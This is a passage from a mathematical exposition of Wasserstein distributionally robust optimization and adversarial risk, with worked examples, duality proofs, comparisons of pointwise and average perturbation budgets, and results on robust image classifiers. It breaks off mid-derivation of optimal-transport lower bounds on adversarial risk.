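$$\sup_{Q \,:\, T_c(P,Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\lambda(X)] \Big\}, \qquad \ell_\lambda(x) = \sup_{z} \big\{ \ell(z) - \lambda\, c(x,z) \big\}.$$

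The function $\ell_\lambda$ is the robust surrogate loss. Its value at $x$ is the highest loss an opponent can achieve by replacing $x$ with any point $z$, after subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of ground cost. For a ball of radius $r$ in $W_p$, the ground cost is $d^p$ and the budget $\rho$ is $r^p$.

One half of the equality takes two lines. By definition, $\ell(z) \le \ell_\lambda(x) + \lambda c(x,z)$ for all $x$ and $z$. Averaging this over a coupling of $P$ and $Q$ that costs at most $\rho$ gives

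$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\lambda(X)] + \lambda\rho.$$

Every $\lambda \ge 0$ therefore gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case risk, even if it is not the best one.

The dual formula is Kantorovich duality with one of the price functions already chosen. When $P$ and $Q$ are both known, the dual problem optimizes over both collection prices and delivery prices. Here $Q$ is free, and Gao and Kleywegt derive the upper bound by using $\ell/\lambda$ as the delivery prices. The best collection prices are then the c-transform of $\ell/\lambda$, which equals $-\ell_\lambda/\lambda$.

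The left side of the formula is a search over every distribution in the ball, continuous ones included. Kuhn and colleagues call it nature's subproblem. According to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, the best earlier method looked for a worst-case distribution with a fixed number of atoms. This was a non-convex problem, and the solver had no guarantee of finding the global optimum. The right side needs only a scalar $\lambda$ and, at each data point, a search for a single point $z$. With $n$ samples there are $n$ such searches, which can run in parallel. The objective is convex in $\lambda$, because each surrogate loss is a supremum of functions that are linear in $\lambda$. A modeller who also wants to choose the parameters $\theta$ can minimise over $\theta$ and $\lambda$ together:

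$$\min_{\theta,\; \lambda \ge 0} \; \Big\{ \lambda\rho + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sup_z \big\{ \ell(\theta,z) - \lambda\, c(x_i,z) \big\} \Big\}.$$

The search at each data point can still be hard. If it stops short of the maximum, the computed surrogate loss is too small and the result may no longer be an upper bound. This is a concern for neural networks, where gradient methods usually find only approximate maxima.

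When the ground cost is the distance, the Lipschitz bound is the special case $\lambda = L$. No move then raises the loss by more than its penalty, so $\ell_L = \ell$ and the bound is $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + L\rho$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the largest value of the loss anywhere. An intermediate $\lambda$ may give a useful guarantee when neither of these does.

### Four points and a budget of 0.1

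Suppose a classifier correctly labels four equally weighted points that lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 from the decision boundary. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and a point on the boundary counts as an error. An adversary may move the inputs, but not change the labels, as long as the new distribution stays within $W_1$ distance 0.1 of the original.

The opponent causes the most error by moving the points nearest the boundary first. Each point has a mass of ¼, so moving the one at 0.1 uses 0.025 of the transport budget and moving the one at 0.2 uses 0.05, which leaves 0.025. Moving all the mass of the point at 0.5 would take 0.125, so the opponent can move only a fifth of it. The resulting error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.55.

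To check that no other distribution in the ball has higher risk, we compute the dual. Moving a point at distance $a$ from the boundary across it raises the loss by 1 but incurs a penalty of $\lambda a$, so the point's surrogate loss is $\max(1 - \lambda a, 0)$.

| $\lambda$ | $\lambda\rho$ | Surrogate loss at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | Average | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
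| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

At $\lambda = 2$ the bound is 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55, exactly the error that the opponent achieved, so both are optimal.

The multiplier $\lambda$ takes the value at which the opponent's total transport cost can equal the budget. When $\lambda$ is slightly below 2, moving the point at 0.5 gains more than $\lambda$ times its transport cost, so the opponent moves it, and the total transport cost is 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.2. When $\lambda$ is slightly above 2, the opponent leaves that point in place, and the total drops to 0.075. The budget of 0.1 lies between these totals, so $\lambda$ = 2. At this value, the opponent does equally well moving any fraction of the mass at 0.5, and the fraction that uses exactly the whole budget is (0.1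 − 0.075) / (0.2 − 0.075) = 0.2.

The optimal multiplier in the dual formula is also the rate at which the worst-case risk rises with the radius. While the opponent is moving the point at distance 0.5, each extra 0.01 of radius lets it move another 0.02 of mass to the boundary, which raises the error by 0.02. The rate falls as the radius grows, from 10 for the point at 0.1 to 5, 2 and then 1 for the points farther out. Once the radius reaches 0.45, all four points are on the boundary and the error is 1, so increasing the radius further has no effect.

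### What worst-case distributions look like

*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) gives two conditions that identify a worst-case plan together with an optimal $\lambda$. First, all mass starting at $x$ must go to points $z$ where $\ell(z) - \lambda c(x,z)$ is as large as possible. Second, the plan must use the whole budget if $\lambda$ is positive. When $\lambda$ is zero, the plan may leave some of the budget unused, and the first condition requires all the mass to end up where the loss is highest.

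For $n$ equally weighted samples, Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most $n + 1$ points. It moves every sample whole except possibly one, which it splits between two destinations. This is because, once the candidate destinations are known, dividing the mass between them is a linear program with a single budget constraint, which has a solution with at most one fractional split. In the example, the split point leaves four fifths of its mass at 0.5 and sends the rest to the boundary. That fifth travels five times the radius, which is allowed because the radius limits only the average distance moved.

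If the opponent had to move each sample whole, the error in the example would be 0.5. Gao and Kleywegt prove that if each sample is replaced with $K$ copies of weight $1/(nK)$, and each copy is moved whole, the result converges to the worst-case risk as $K$ grows, under a bound on how fast the loss can change. In the example, $K = 5$ is enough to reach the worst-case risk exactly. Of the 20 copies, the opponent moves the five at 0.1, the five at 0.2 and one at 0.5, for an average transport cost of exactly 0.1 and an error of 11/20.

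The opponent does not need to split a sample between several destinations when the loss is concave, the space is convex and the ground cost is a power of a norm with exponent at least 1. Any split mass can be gathered at the average of its destinations, which gives each sample a single adversarial version. This does not lower the expected loss, because the loss is concave, or raise the transport cost, because the ground cost is convex.

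#### When no worst case exists

In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, the single data point is 0 and the loss is $\max(0, z-1)$ on the real line. Within a $W_1$ radius of $\rho$, an opponent can move a small fraction $q$ of the mass to $\rho/q$. If $q$ is less than $\rho$, the expected loss is $q(\rho/q - 1) = \rho - q$. This approaches $\rho$ as $q$ shrinks, but no distribution in the ball reaches it. At $\lambda = 1$ the surrogate loss at 0 is zero, so the dual gives an upper bound of $\rho$, which is therefore the supremum. This value comes from increasingly rare and extreme outcomes, which may not be the shift the modeller had in mind.

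Gao and Kleywegt trace this behaviour to the growth rate of the loss, the limiting ratio of the increase in loss to the ground cost for very distant points. If $\lambda$ is below the growth rate, moving mass far enough away can increase the loss by arbitrarily more than $\lambda$ times the ground cost, so the surrogate loss is infinite. On Euclidean space, a worst-case distribution exists whenever some optimal $\lambda$ is strictly above the growth rate. In the example, the optimal $\lambda$ and the growth rate both equal 1, so this condition fails.

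If the growth rate is infinite, so is the worst-case risk at every positive radius. This happens for squared loss in a $W_1$ ball. Gao and Kleywegt therefore recommend an order $p$ high enough for $d^p$ to keep up with the loss. For the loss $z^2$ and the ground cost $(x-z)^2$, any $\lambda > 1$ gives

$$\ell_\lambda(x) = \sup_z \big\{ z^2 - \lambda(x-z)^2 \big\} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - 1}\,x^2,$$

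with the maximum at $z = \lambda x/(\lambda - 1)$. Let $m^2 > 0$ be the average of $x^2$ under $P$, and let $r$ be the $W_2$ radius, so that the budget is $r^2$. Minimising $\lambda r^2 + \lambda m^2/(\lambda-1)$ gives $\lambda = 1 + m/r$ and a worst-case risk of $(m + r)^2$. The opponent stretches every point away from zero by the same factor, $1 + r/m$. No small group of points bears the whole shift.

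#### Worst-case probabilities

The four-point calculation is simpler for a continuous nominal distribution because no single point has mass to split. Let $A$ be a closed set of bad outcomes. The opponent gains 1 by moving a point into $A$, so it does this whenever the cost is at most $1/\lambda$. Blanchet and Murthy conclude that the worst-case probability of $A$ equals the nominal probability of the larger set of points that can reach $A$ at a cost of at most $1/\lambda$. The level $1/\lambda$ is the one at which moving all of these points uses up the budget.

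They apply this to an insurer that starts with a capital of $u$, collects premiums, pays claims and goes bankrupt if its reserve reaches zero within 100 time units. Each data point is an entire path of the reserve over time. The nominal model replaces the random claims with Brownian motion, a continuous random path with a closed formula for the probability of bankruptcy. A Kullback-Leibler ball would not work here, because paths that jump with each claim have an infinite divergence from Brownian motion. With a transport ball, the worst-case probability equals the nominal probability for an insurer with less capital, which is 50.78 when the actual capital is 100 and 69.40 when it is 200.

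Blanchet and Murthy tested the method on claims from a heavy-tailed distribution, choosing the radius from the claims data. They compared the results with an approximation to the true probability of bankruptcy that becomes accurate for large $u$. At $u = 200$, the Brownian estimate was about 19 million times too small, while the worst-case value was about 11 times too large. Keeping the probability of bankruptcy below 1% requires capital of 60 under the Brownian model and about 200 under the worst-case calculation.

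### Why the formula holds

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove the formula by letting the budget vary and applying convex duality for functions of one real variable. Let $V(\rho)$ be the worst-case risk at budget $\rho$, and assume that the nominal expected loss is not $-\infty$.

The proof starts by showing that $V$ is concave. Suppose that $Q_0$ has a transport cost of at most $\rho_0$ from $P$, and $Q_1$ a cost of at most $\rho_1$. For $t$ between 0 and 1, consider the mixture $(1-t)Q_0 + tQ_1$. Mixing a coupling for $Q_0$ with a coupling for $Q_1$ in the same proportions gives a coupling for the mixture, so its cost is at most $(1-t)\rho_0 + t\rho_1$. Its expected loss is the corresponding average of the two expected losses. Taking the supremum over $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ gives

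$$V\big((1-t)\rho_0 + t\rho_1\big) \ge (1-t)V(\rho_0) + tV(\rho_1).$$

$V$ also never decreases, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. In the four-point example, its graph consists of straight pieces with slopes 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.

Next, the proof replaces the limit on the budget by a charge for using it. For $\lambda \ge 0$, define

$$G(\lambda) = \sup_{\rho \ge 0} \big\{ V(\rho) - \lambda\rho \big\}.$$

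Apart from signs, this is the Legendre transform of $V$. Geometrically, $G(\lambda)$ is the height at which the lowest line of slope $\lambda$ that stays on or above the graph of $V$ meets the vertical axis. Now insert the definition of $V$. For a given $Q$, the budget that costs least is exactly $T_c(P,Q)$, so

$$G(\lambda) = \sup_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] - \lambda\, T_c(P,Q) \big\}.$$

This is the penalised problem, in which the opponent may choose any distribution with a finite transport cost, but a multiple of that cost is subtracted from the expected loss. In the four-point example, $G(2) = 0.55 - 2 \cdot 0.1 = 0.35$, which is the average surrogate loss in the table.

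A second transform recovers $V$ from $G$. By the definition of $G$, we have $V(\rho) \le \lambda\rho + G(\lambda)$ for every $\lambda$. If $V$ is finite, then at any $\rho > 0$ some line touches its graph and lies on or above it everywhere else, because $V$ is concave. The slope of that line is a value of $\lambda$ for which equality holds, and it is not negative because $V$ never decreases. Hence

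$$V(\rho) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \big\{ \lambda\rho + G(\lambda) \big\} \qquad \text{for all } \rho > 0.$$

If $V$ is infinite at one budget, it is infinite at every positive budget because it is concave. $G$ is then infinite too, so the equality still holds.

It remains to calculate $G$. The transport cost is an infimum over couplings, and its minus sign turns this into a supremum. Since $Q$ is free as well, the two searches merge into one:

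$$G(\lambda) = \sup_{\pi \,:\, X \sim P} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[ \ell(Y) - \lambda\, c(X,Y) \big].$$

The joint distribution $\pi$ must start from $P$ but may end anywhere, so choosing $\pi$ means choosing where to send the mass at each starting point $x$. Only the shared budget linked these choices, and the penalty $\lambda$ has replaced it, so the opponent can now choose separately for each $x$. The best choice is a point $z$ that maximizes $\ell(z) - \lambda c(x,z)$, or nearly maximizes it if there is no maximum. This moves the supremum inside the expectation and gives $G(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\lambda(X)]$. This step needs no further assumption for finitely many data points, but for a general $P$ it needs a measurability condition, which Zhang and colleagues prove is necessary and sufficient for the formula to hold at all positive budgets.

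Gao and Kleywegt had earlier found a longer proof that constructs nearly worst-case distributions. They show that the slope of the dual objective in $\lambda$ is the budget minus the amount the opponent uses at that $\lambda$. In the four-point example, the slope is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for $\lambda$ between 1 and 2, and 0.1 − 0.075 = 0.025 between 2 and 5. When the minimum lies above the growth rate, the opponent uses more than the budget at slightly lower $\lambda$ and less at slightly higher $\lambda$. A mixture of the two plans can then use exactly the budget, and its expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the dual value. A separate construction handles a minimum at the growth rate itself.

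### The exception at radius zero

The argument with the touching line works only for $\rho > 0$, because a concave function can jump at the end of its domain. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example where $V$ jumps at $\rho = 0$. The nominal distribution puts all its mass at 0 on the real line, the ground cost is the distance, and the loss is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else.

At radius zero, the ball contains only the nominal distribution, so the worst-case risk is 0. At any positive radius, an opponent can move all the mass by a tiny distance, and the worst-case risk is 1. The surrogate loss at 0 is

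$$\ell_\lambda(0) = \sup_z \big\{ \ell(z) - \lambda|z| \big\} = 1$$

for every $\lambda$, because $z$ can be as close to 0 as we like without being 0. The dual value at $\rho = 0$ is therefore 1, when the true value is 0. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because a high price per unit of distance cannot deter a move of almost no distance.

The loss in this example is not upper semicontinuous. An upper semicontinuous function can only jump up at a limit. A classifier's 0-1 loss is upper semicontinuous if points on the decision boundary count as errors, but not if they count as correct, in which case a data point exactly on the boundary reproduces the jump in the example. If the nominal distribution puts no mass on the boundary, this choice does not affect the worst-case risk at radius zero.

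Because of this jump, the worst-case risk need not converge to the true risk as the radius shrinks with more data, even when the nominal distribution equals the true distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show this with a version of the same example on the interval $[0,1]$.

Upper semicontinuity alone does not guarantee that the formula holds at radius zero because, as Gao and Kleywegt point out, the loss may grow faster than the ground cost. With squared loss, the distance as ground cost and all the nominal mass at 0, the risk at radius zero is 0, but the surrogate loss is infinite for every $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues give a sufficient condition that excludes both failures. Moving from $x$ to $z$ must never raise the loss by more than $\varphi(c(x,z))$, for a fixed continuous concave function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(0) = 0$. By Jensen's inequality, a small average cost then allows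 only a small average increase in the loss. An $L$-Lipschitz loss satisfies the condition in a $W_1$ ball, with $\varphi(t) = Lt$.

### How the assumptions widened

According to Kuhn and colleagues, early work on balls of distributions assumed the data could take only finitely many values. From 2015 onwards, several groups removed this restriction under different assumptions.

| | Nominal distribution | Space | Ground cost | Loss |
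|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | Empirical | Closed convex subset of Euclidean space | A norm | Maximum of finitely many upper semicontinuous concave functions |
| Blanchet and Murthy | Any | Polish | Lower semicontinuous, zero only for no move | Upper semicontinuous, with finite nominal expectation |
| Gao and Kleywegt | Any with finite $p$-th moment | Polish | A distance to the power $p \ge 1$ | Upper semicontinuous |
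| Zhang and colleagues | Any | Any on which the supremum may move inside the expectation | Any measurable cost, zero for no move | Any measurable loss with nominal expectation above $-\infty$ |

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assumed the most because they wanted a problem that standard software could solve. With $n$ samples and a loss that is the maximum of $K$ concave functions, the search for a worst $z$ splits into $nK$ concave maximisations, and they turn the dual into one finite convex program. The hinge loss of a linear classifier is one such loss, since it is the maximum of zero and a linear function of the input. The program is linear if the loss is piecewise linear, the norm is the 1-norm or the maximum norm, and linear inequalities describe the space. Their assumptions also make the formula valid at radius zero.

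Blanchet and Murthy wanted the formula to cover random paths, which form an infinite-dimensional space, so they could not use the compactness argument from ordinary Kantorovich duality. The couplings of two fixed distributions form a compact set, but here only one distribution is fixed, and mass can escape to infinity. They therefore proved the formula on compact spaces first and extended it by approximation.

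Gao and Kleywegt published their result independently a few days later. Blanchet and Murthy objected that the proof seemed to require closed balls to be compact. This fails in infinite-dimensional spaces, so the requirement would exclude the path spaces in Blanchet and Murthy's applications. The table gives the assumptions of Gao and Kleywegt's early version. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2023 journal version covers arbitrary losses.

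Dropping the semicontinuity assumption is useful when the loss is itself the result of an optimisation. In a sequential decision problem, the loss at one stage includes the worst-case loss from all later stages, and the modeller cannot directly control how regular that function is. Zhang and colleagues use their theorem to justify the dual formula at every stage of such a problem, for general state spaces and transport costs that are powers of a distance.

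*Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) returns to random paths and also varies the constraint, defining the set of plausible models by several transport costs at once, each with its own budget. A modeller can then limit different kinds of change separately, but must search over several multipliers.

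## Adversarial perturbations as transport with a limit on every move

The radius of a $W_1$ ball limits only the average distance that probability mass moves. An attacker who may alter any image, but only imperceptibly, faces a limit on every move, which corresponds to a bound on $W_\infty$.

### Adversarial risk

Write a data point as $z = (x, y)$, with input $x$ and label $y$, and let $\epsilon$ be the pointwise budget, the greatest distance an adversary may move any single input. The adversarial risk of a model is its expected loss when every input moves to the worst place within reach:

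$$R_\epsilon(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[ \sup_{x' \,:\, d(x,x') \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, (x', y)) \Big].$$

The loss still uses the original label. Adversarial training, as Madry and colleagues formulated it in 2018, looks for the $\theta$ that minimises this quantity.

Under 0-1 loss, the supremum is 1 if some point within $\epsilon$ of the input gets the wrong label, and 0 otherwise. In the four-point example, the inputs lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 from the decision boundary. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, only the first can reach the boundary, so the adversarial risk is 0.25.

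To express this as transport, we need a distance between labelled points. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, use the distance between the inputs when the labels agree and infinity when they differ. The $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $P$ then contains the distributions that an adversary can produce by moving each input at most $\epsilon$ and keeping its label. Any finite distance above $\epsilon$ between points with different labels would have the same effect here, since no single move may exceed $\epsilon$. If the limit applied only to the average distance moved, a finite distance would let the adversary change some labels.

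### Why the two risks are equal

The claim is that

$$\sup_{Q \,:\, W_\infty(P,Q) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)] = R_\epsilon(\theta).$$

One direction follows from the existence, for any $Q$ in the ball, of a coupling of $P$ and $Q$ under which the original point $Z$ and the moved point $Z'$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart with probability 1. The supremum at $Z$ is taken over points that include $Z'$, so the loss at $Z'$ can't exceed it. Averaging over the coupling gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)] \le R_\epsilon(\theta)$.

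This argument requires a coupling with no move longer than $\epsilon$. Since $W_\infty$ is an infimum, its definition only guarantees couplings whose longest move is below $\epsilon + 1/n$, for each $n$. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) shows that some subsequence of these couplings converges to one with no move longer than $\epsilon$.

The step can fail for an arbitrary ground cost. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the data are uniform on the left edge of a unit square and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. Crossing the square horizontally costs 102, and crossing it at a slant costs 101 plus the vertical displacement. If no move may cost more than 101, no point can reach the right edge, so the expected supremum is 0. But the whole left edge can be moved onto the right edge with arbitrarily small vertical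 displacements, so the infimum over couplings of the largest move cost is 101. The uniform distribution on the right edge is therefore in the ball, and the worst-case risk is 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk equals the expected supremum on Polish spaces whenever the cost is finite and continuous.

The other direction uses a map that sends each input to its worst neighbour, the point within $\epsilon$ where the loss is highest. Pairing every input with its destination gives a coupling with no move longer than $\epsilon$, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball, and its expected loss is $R_\epsilon(\theta)$. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018), by Tu, Zhang and Tao, uses this map to bound adversarial risk by the worst-case risk over a $W_1$ ball of the same radius. Pydi and Jog object that this proof, like an earlier one by Staib and Jegelka, assumes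 that every input has a worst neighbour and that the map to it is measurable, neither of which is true in general.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, repair the argument by sending each input to a point whose loss is within $\delta$ of the supremum. A measurable selection theorem guarantees that these points can be chosen so that the map is measurable. The resulting distribution has expected loss at least $R_\epsilon(\theta) - \delta$, and $\delta$ can be as small as we like.

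The equality also follows from the dual formula for worst-case risk. Let the ground cost be 0 for moves of at most $\epsilon$ that keep the label, and infinite for all others. Distributions in the $W_\infty$ ball then have zero transport cost and all others have infinite cost, so every positive budget $\rho$ gives the same ball. For every multiplier $\lambda$, the robust surrogate loss is the supremum of the loss over the $\epsilon$-ball, and $\lambda$ drops out of the formula. Because the inputs share no budget, the adversary can treat each one separately and never gains by splitting an input's mass.

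### Four definitions of the adversary

Authors have defined adversarial risk in several ways, and the 2022 paper by Pydi and Jog works out when four of them give the same number:

- $R_{\sup}$ is the expected supremum above.
- $R_{\text{map}}$ allows only measurable transport maps. For each label $y$ the adversary picks a measurable function $f_y$ and moves $x$ to $f_y(x)$, at most $\epsilon$ away.
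- $R_{\text{ker}}$ allows Markov kernels, which make the move random. For each input and label the adversary picks a probability distribution over destinations within $\epsilon$ and draws from it.
- $R_{\text{ball}}$ lets the adversary replace the distribution of inputs for each label by any other within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$.

They satisfy

$$R_{\text{map}} \le R_{\text{ker}} \le R_{\text{ball}},$$

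because a map is a kernel that always draws the same destination, and every kernel produces a distribution in the ball. The 2019 paper by Pydi and Jog proves that the second inequality is an equality on separable Hilbert spaces, which include Euclidean space. Given a coupling with no move longer than $\epsilon$, the conditional distribution of the destination given the starting point is itself a kernel with the right budget. The coupling argument adds $R_{\text{ball}} \le R_{\sup}$, as long as the supremum is measurable.

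For a binary classifier that assigns label 1 on a region $A$, $R_{\sup}$ can be described geometrically. An adversary can make the classifier err on an input with label 0 exactly when the input lies in the expansion of $A$, the union of all closed balls of radius $\epsilon$ centred in $A$. For inputs with label 1, the same holds for the expansion of the complement of $A$. The expansion of a Borel set may not be Borel, so some authors instead use the closed expansion, the set of all points at distance at most $\epsilon$ from $A$. The closed expansion can include points that the adversary cannot move into $A$. For example, if $A$ is the open interval $(0,1)$, the point $-\epsilon$ is at distance $\epsilon$ from $A$, but a move of length $\epsilon$ takes it only to 0, which is outside $A$.

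Pydi and Jog establish these agreements:

| Loss | Space | Regularity | Definitions that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | Polish | Borel region $A$ | $R_{\sup}$, $R_{\text{map}}$, $R_{\text{ball}}$ |
| 0-1 | Euclidean | Lebesgue measurable region $A$ | $R_{\sup}$, $R_{\text{ball}}$ |
| 0-1 | Euclidean | Lebesgue measurable $A$, and both classes have densities | $R_{\sup}$, $R_{\text{map}}$, $R_{\text{ball}}$ and the closed expansion |
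| General | Polish | Upper semi-analytic in the input | $R_{\sup}$, $R_{\text{ball}}$ |
| General | Euclidean | Lebesgue measurable in the input | $R_{\sup}$, $R_{\text{ball}}$ |
| General | Polish | Upper semicontinuous in the input | All four |

Upper semi-analytic losses include every Borel measurable loss, so the fourth row covers almost any loss a modeller would use. The results for Polish spaces extend the probability distributions to all universally measurable sets.

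The condition in the last row seems stronger than the equality needs. For any finite upper semi-analytic loss, the nearly worst maps from the repaired proof bring $R_{\text{map}}$ within $\delta$ of $R_{\sup}$. Upper semicontinuity also gives a map that attains the supremum, though the proof treats closed balls as compact, which is true in Euclidean space but false in infinite-dimensional ones.

### A limit on each move and a limit on the average

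A pointwise budget of 0.1 and a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 describe adversaries of very different strength. The table gives the worst-case error for the four points and for a second classifier that is correct on all its inputs, each of which is 0.11 from the boundary.

| Constraint | Four points | All inputs at 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| $W_\infty \le 0.1$ | 0.25 | 0 |
| $W_2 \le 0.1$ | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| $W_1 \le 0.1$ | 0.55 | 0.91 |

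Under the pointwise budget, the adversary cannot make use of the 0.1 allowance for the input at distance 1. Under an average budget, it can leave that input in place and use the allowance to move inputs closer to the boundary. The second classifier is robust to pointwise attacks of size 0.1, yet a $W_1$ adversary can push 0.1/0.11, or 91%, of the mass across the boundary by leaving the remaining 9% in place. A $W_2$ budget counts squared distance, so long moves use up disproportionately more of it, but the adversary can still push 83% across.

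The ordering in each column holds in general. Since $W_p$ never exceeds $W_\infty$, a $W_p$ ball contains the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius, so every model's worst-case risk over the $W_p$ ball is at least as high as over the $W_\infty$ ball.

Pointwise robustness does limit the damage from an average shift if it holds at a larger budget $r$. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) gives a bound of this form. If the shifted distribution $Q$ is within $W_1$ distance $\rho$ of $P$ and labels stay fixed, the error under $Q$ is at most

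$$R_r(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{r}.$$

By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $\rho/r$ of the mass can move farther than $r$ when the average move is $\rho$, so the risk is at most the adversarial risk at budget $r$ plus $\rho/r$. We can choose $r$ to minimize this bound. For the four points and $\rho = 0.1$, taking $r$ just below 0.5 gives about 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, against the exact value of 0.55. The bound requires robustness to large pointwise moves, since keeping $\rho/r$ down to 5% takes an $r$ twenty times as large as $\rho$.

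For small budgets and smooth losses, we can see what separates the two adversaries. Let $g(z)$ be the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, measured in the dual norm. To first order, Bai, Jiang and colleagues find that the worst-case risk rises by

$$\epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_P[g(Z)] \;\text{ over a } W_\infty \text{ ball}, \qquad \epsilon\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[g(Z)^2]} \;\text{ over a } W_2 \text{ ball}.$$

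The second rate is larger unless $g$ is the same at almost every input. If half the inputs have $g = 1$ and the other half have $g = 9$, the two rates are 5 and about 6.4. The $W_2$ adversary moves each input by an amount proportional to $g$, so it moves the second half nine times as far as the first.

The same paper turns this into an attack and tests it on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers trained to withstand pointwise attacks. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack, a strong ensemble of pointwise attacks. When 8/255 was instead a $W_2$ radius, accuracy fell to 45.46%. With Euclidean distance between images and a budget of 1/2, the same change lowered accuracy from 75.78% to 61.69%.

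The attack needed a new loss function for this result. With a loss common in pointwise attacks, the $W_2$ attack left accuracy at 79.00% in the first setting, far above the accuracy under the pointwise attack, even though the $W_2$ adversary has strictly more options. That loss uses up budget on images that the network already gets wrong. Bai, Jiang and colleagues set the loss to a constant on those images, which frees the budget for correctly classified images farther from the boundary. The true worst-case accuracy may still be lower than 45.46%, since any attack gives only an upper limit on it.

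In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on five RobustBench networks and found accuracy drops of 14 to 18 percentage points. The two networks with the highest pointwise accuracy, both around 71%, lost the most. Further training against the $W_2$ attack recovered 1 to 10 points, but every network was still less accurate under the average budget than under the pointwise one.

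The right constraint depends on the purpose. The pointwise budget better describes an attacker who submits one image at a time, because that attacker can't transfer unused allowance from other people's images. But a $W_\infty$ ball around the training sample can be too small, at any radius, to model an unknown population. If the true distribution has unbounded support, some of its mass lies farther than $\epsilon$ from every sample, so the ball does not contain it.

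### When the true label changes

Adversarial risk compares the prediction at the moved input with the label of the original input. If the classifier's boundary in the four-point example is exactly where the true classes meet, the classifier never makes a mistake, but its adversarial risk at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is still 0.25. The adversary moves the input nearest the boundary into the other class's region, where the classifier correctly gives the other label. This counts as an error because the transport cost does not allow labels to change.

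In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguish three definitions of a successful attack. Let $h$ be the classifier, $c$ the true labelling rule and $x'$ the input $x$ after the move. The attack succeeds if $h(x')$ differs from $h(x)$ under the first definition, from $c(x)$ under the second, or from $c(x')$ under the third. The formula for adversarial risk uses the second, which they call corrupted-instance risk. They prefer the third, error-region risk, which is zero for a perfect classifier at any budget. The second and third agree if small moves never change the true label, as with imperceptible edits to a clear photograph.

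Corrupted-instance risk can also be far too low. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits, the true label is 1 when two particular bits are both 1, and the classifier predicts 1 only when those two bits and 18 others are all 1. Its ordinary error is about 25%. According to the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, an adversary who may flip three bits leaves the corrupted-instance risk at about 25%, because turning a prediction of 0 into a 1 usually takes many more flips. But three flips can always produce a string that the classifier gets wrong. The adversary sets the two important bits to 1 and ensures that one of the 18 others is 0, so the error-region risk is 100%.

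Error-region risk can also be expressed as transport if the transport moves only the inputs and the rule $c$ labels them at their destination. It is then the worst-case error over a $W_\infty$ ball of input distributions, that is, under covariate shift with a limit on every move. Computing it requires the true label at points nobody has labelled, which is one reason to use the original label instead. With the original label, however, good training cannot always bring the risk to zero. Pydi and Jog note that an adversarial risk of zero is possible only if the classes lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart, and that when they are closer, a transport cost between the two classes determines the lowest risk any classifier can reach.

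## The lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed how to calculate the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach when the pointwise budget is $\epsilon$. Their method solves a transport problem in which mass moves from one class to the other instead of from the training data to shifted data.

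### Pairing inputs from opposite classes

Suppose that labels 0 and 1 are equally likely, and let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of their inputs in Euclidean space. If an input $x$ from class 0 and an input $x'$ from class 1 are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, the adversary can move either one to their midpoint. The classifier must give the midpoint a single label, so the adversary can make it misclassify at least one of the two inputs.

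A coupling $\pi$ of $P_0$ and $P_1$ pairs up all the inputs in this way. For a given classifier, let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the shares of class 0 and class 1 on which the adversary can cause an error. Every pair at distance $2\epsilon$ or less adds to at least one of these shares, so $v_0 + v_1$ is at least the probability of such a pair. The adversarial risk is $\tfrac12(v_0 + v_1)$, and therefore

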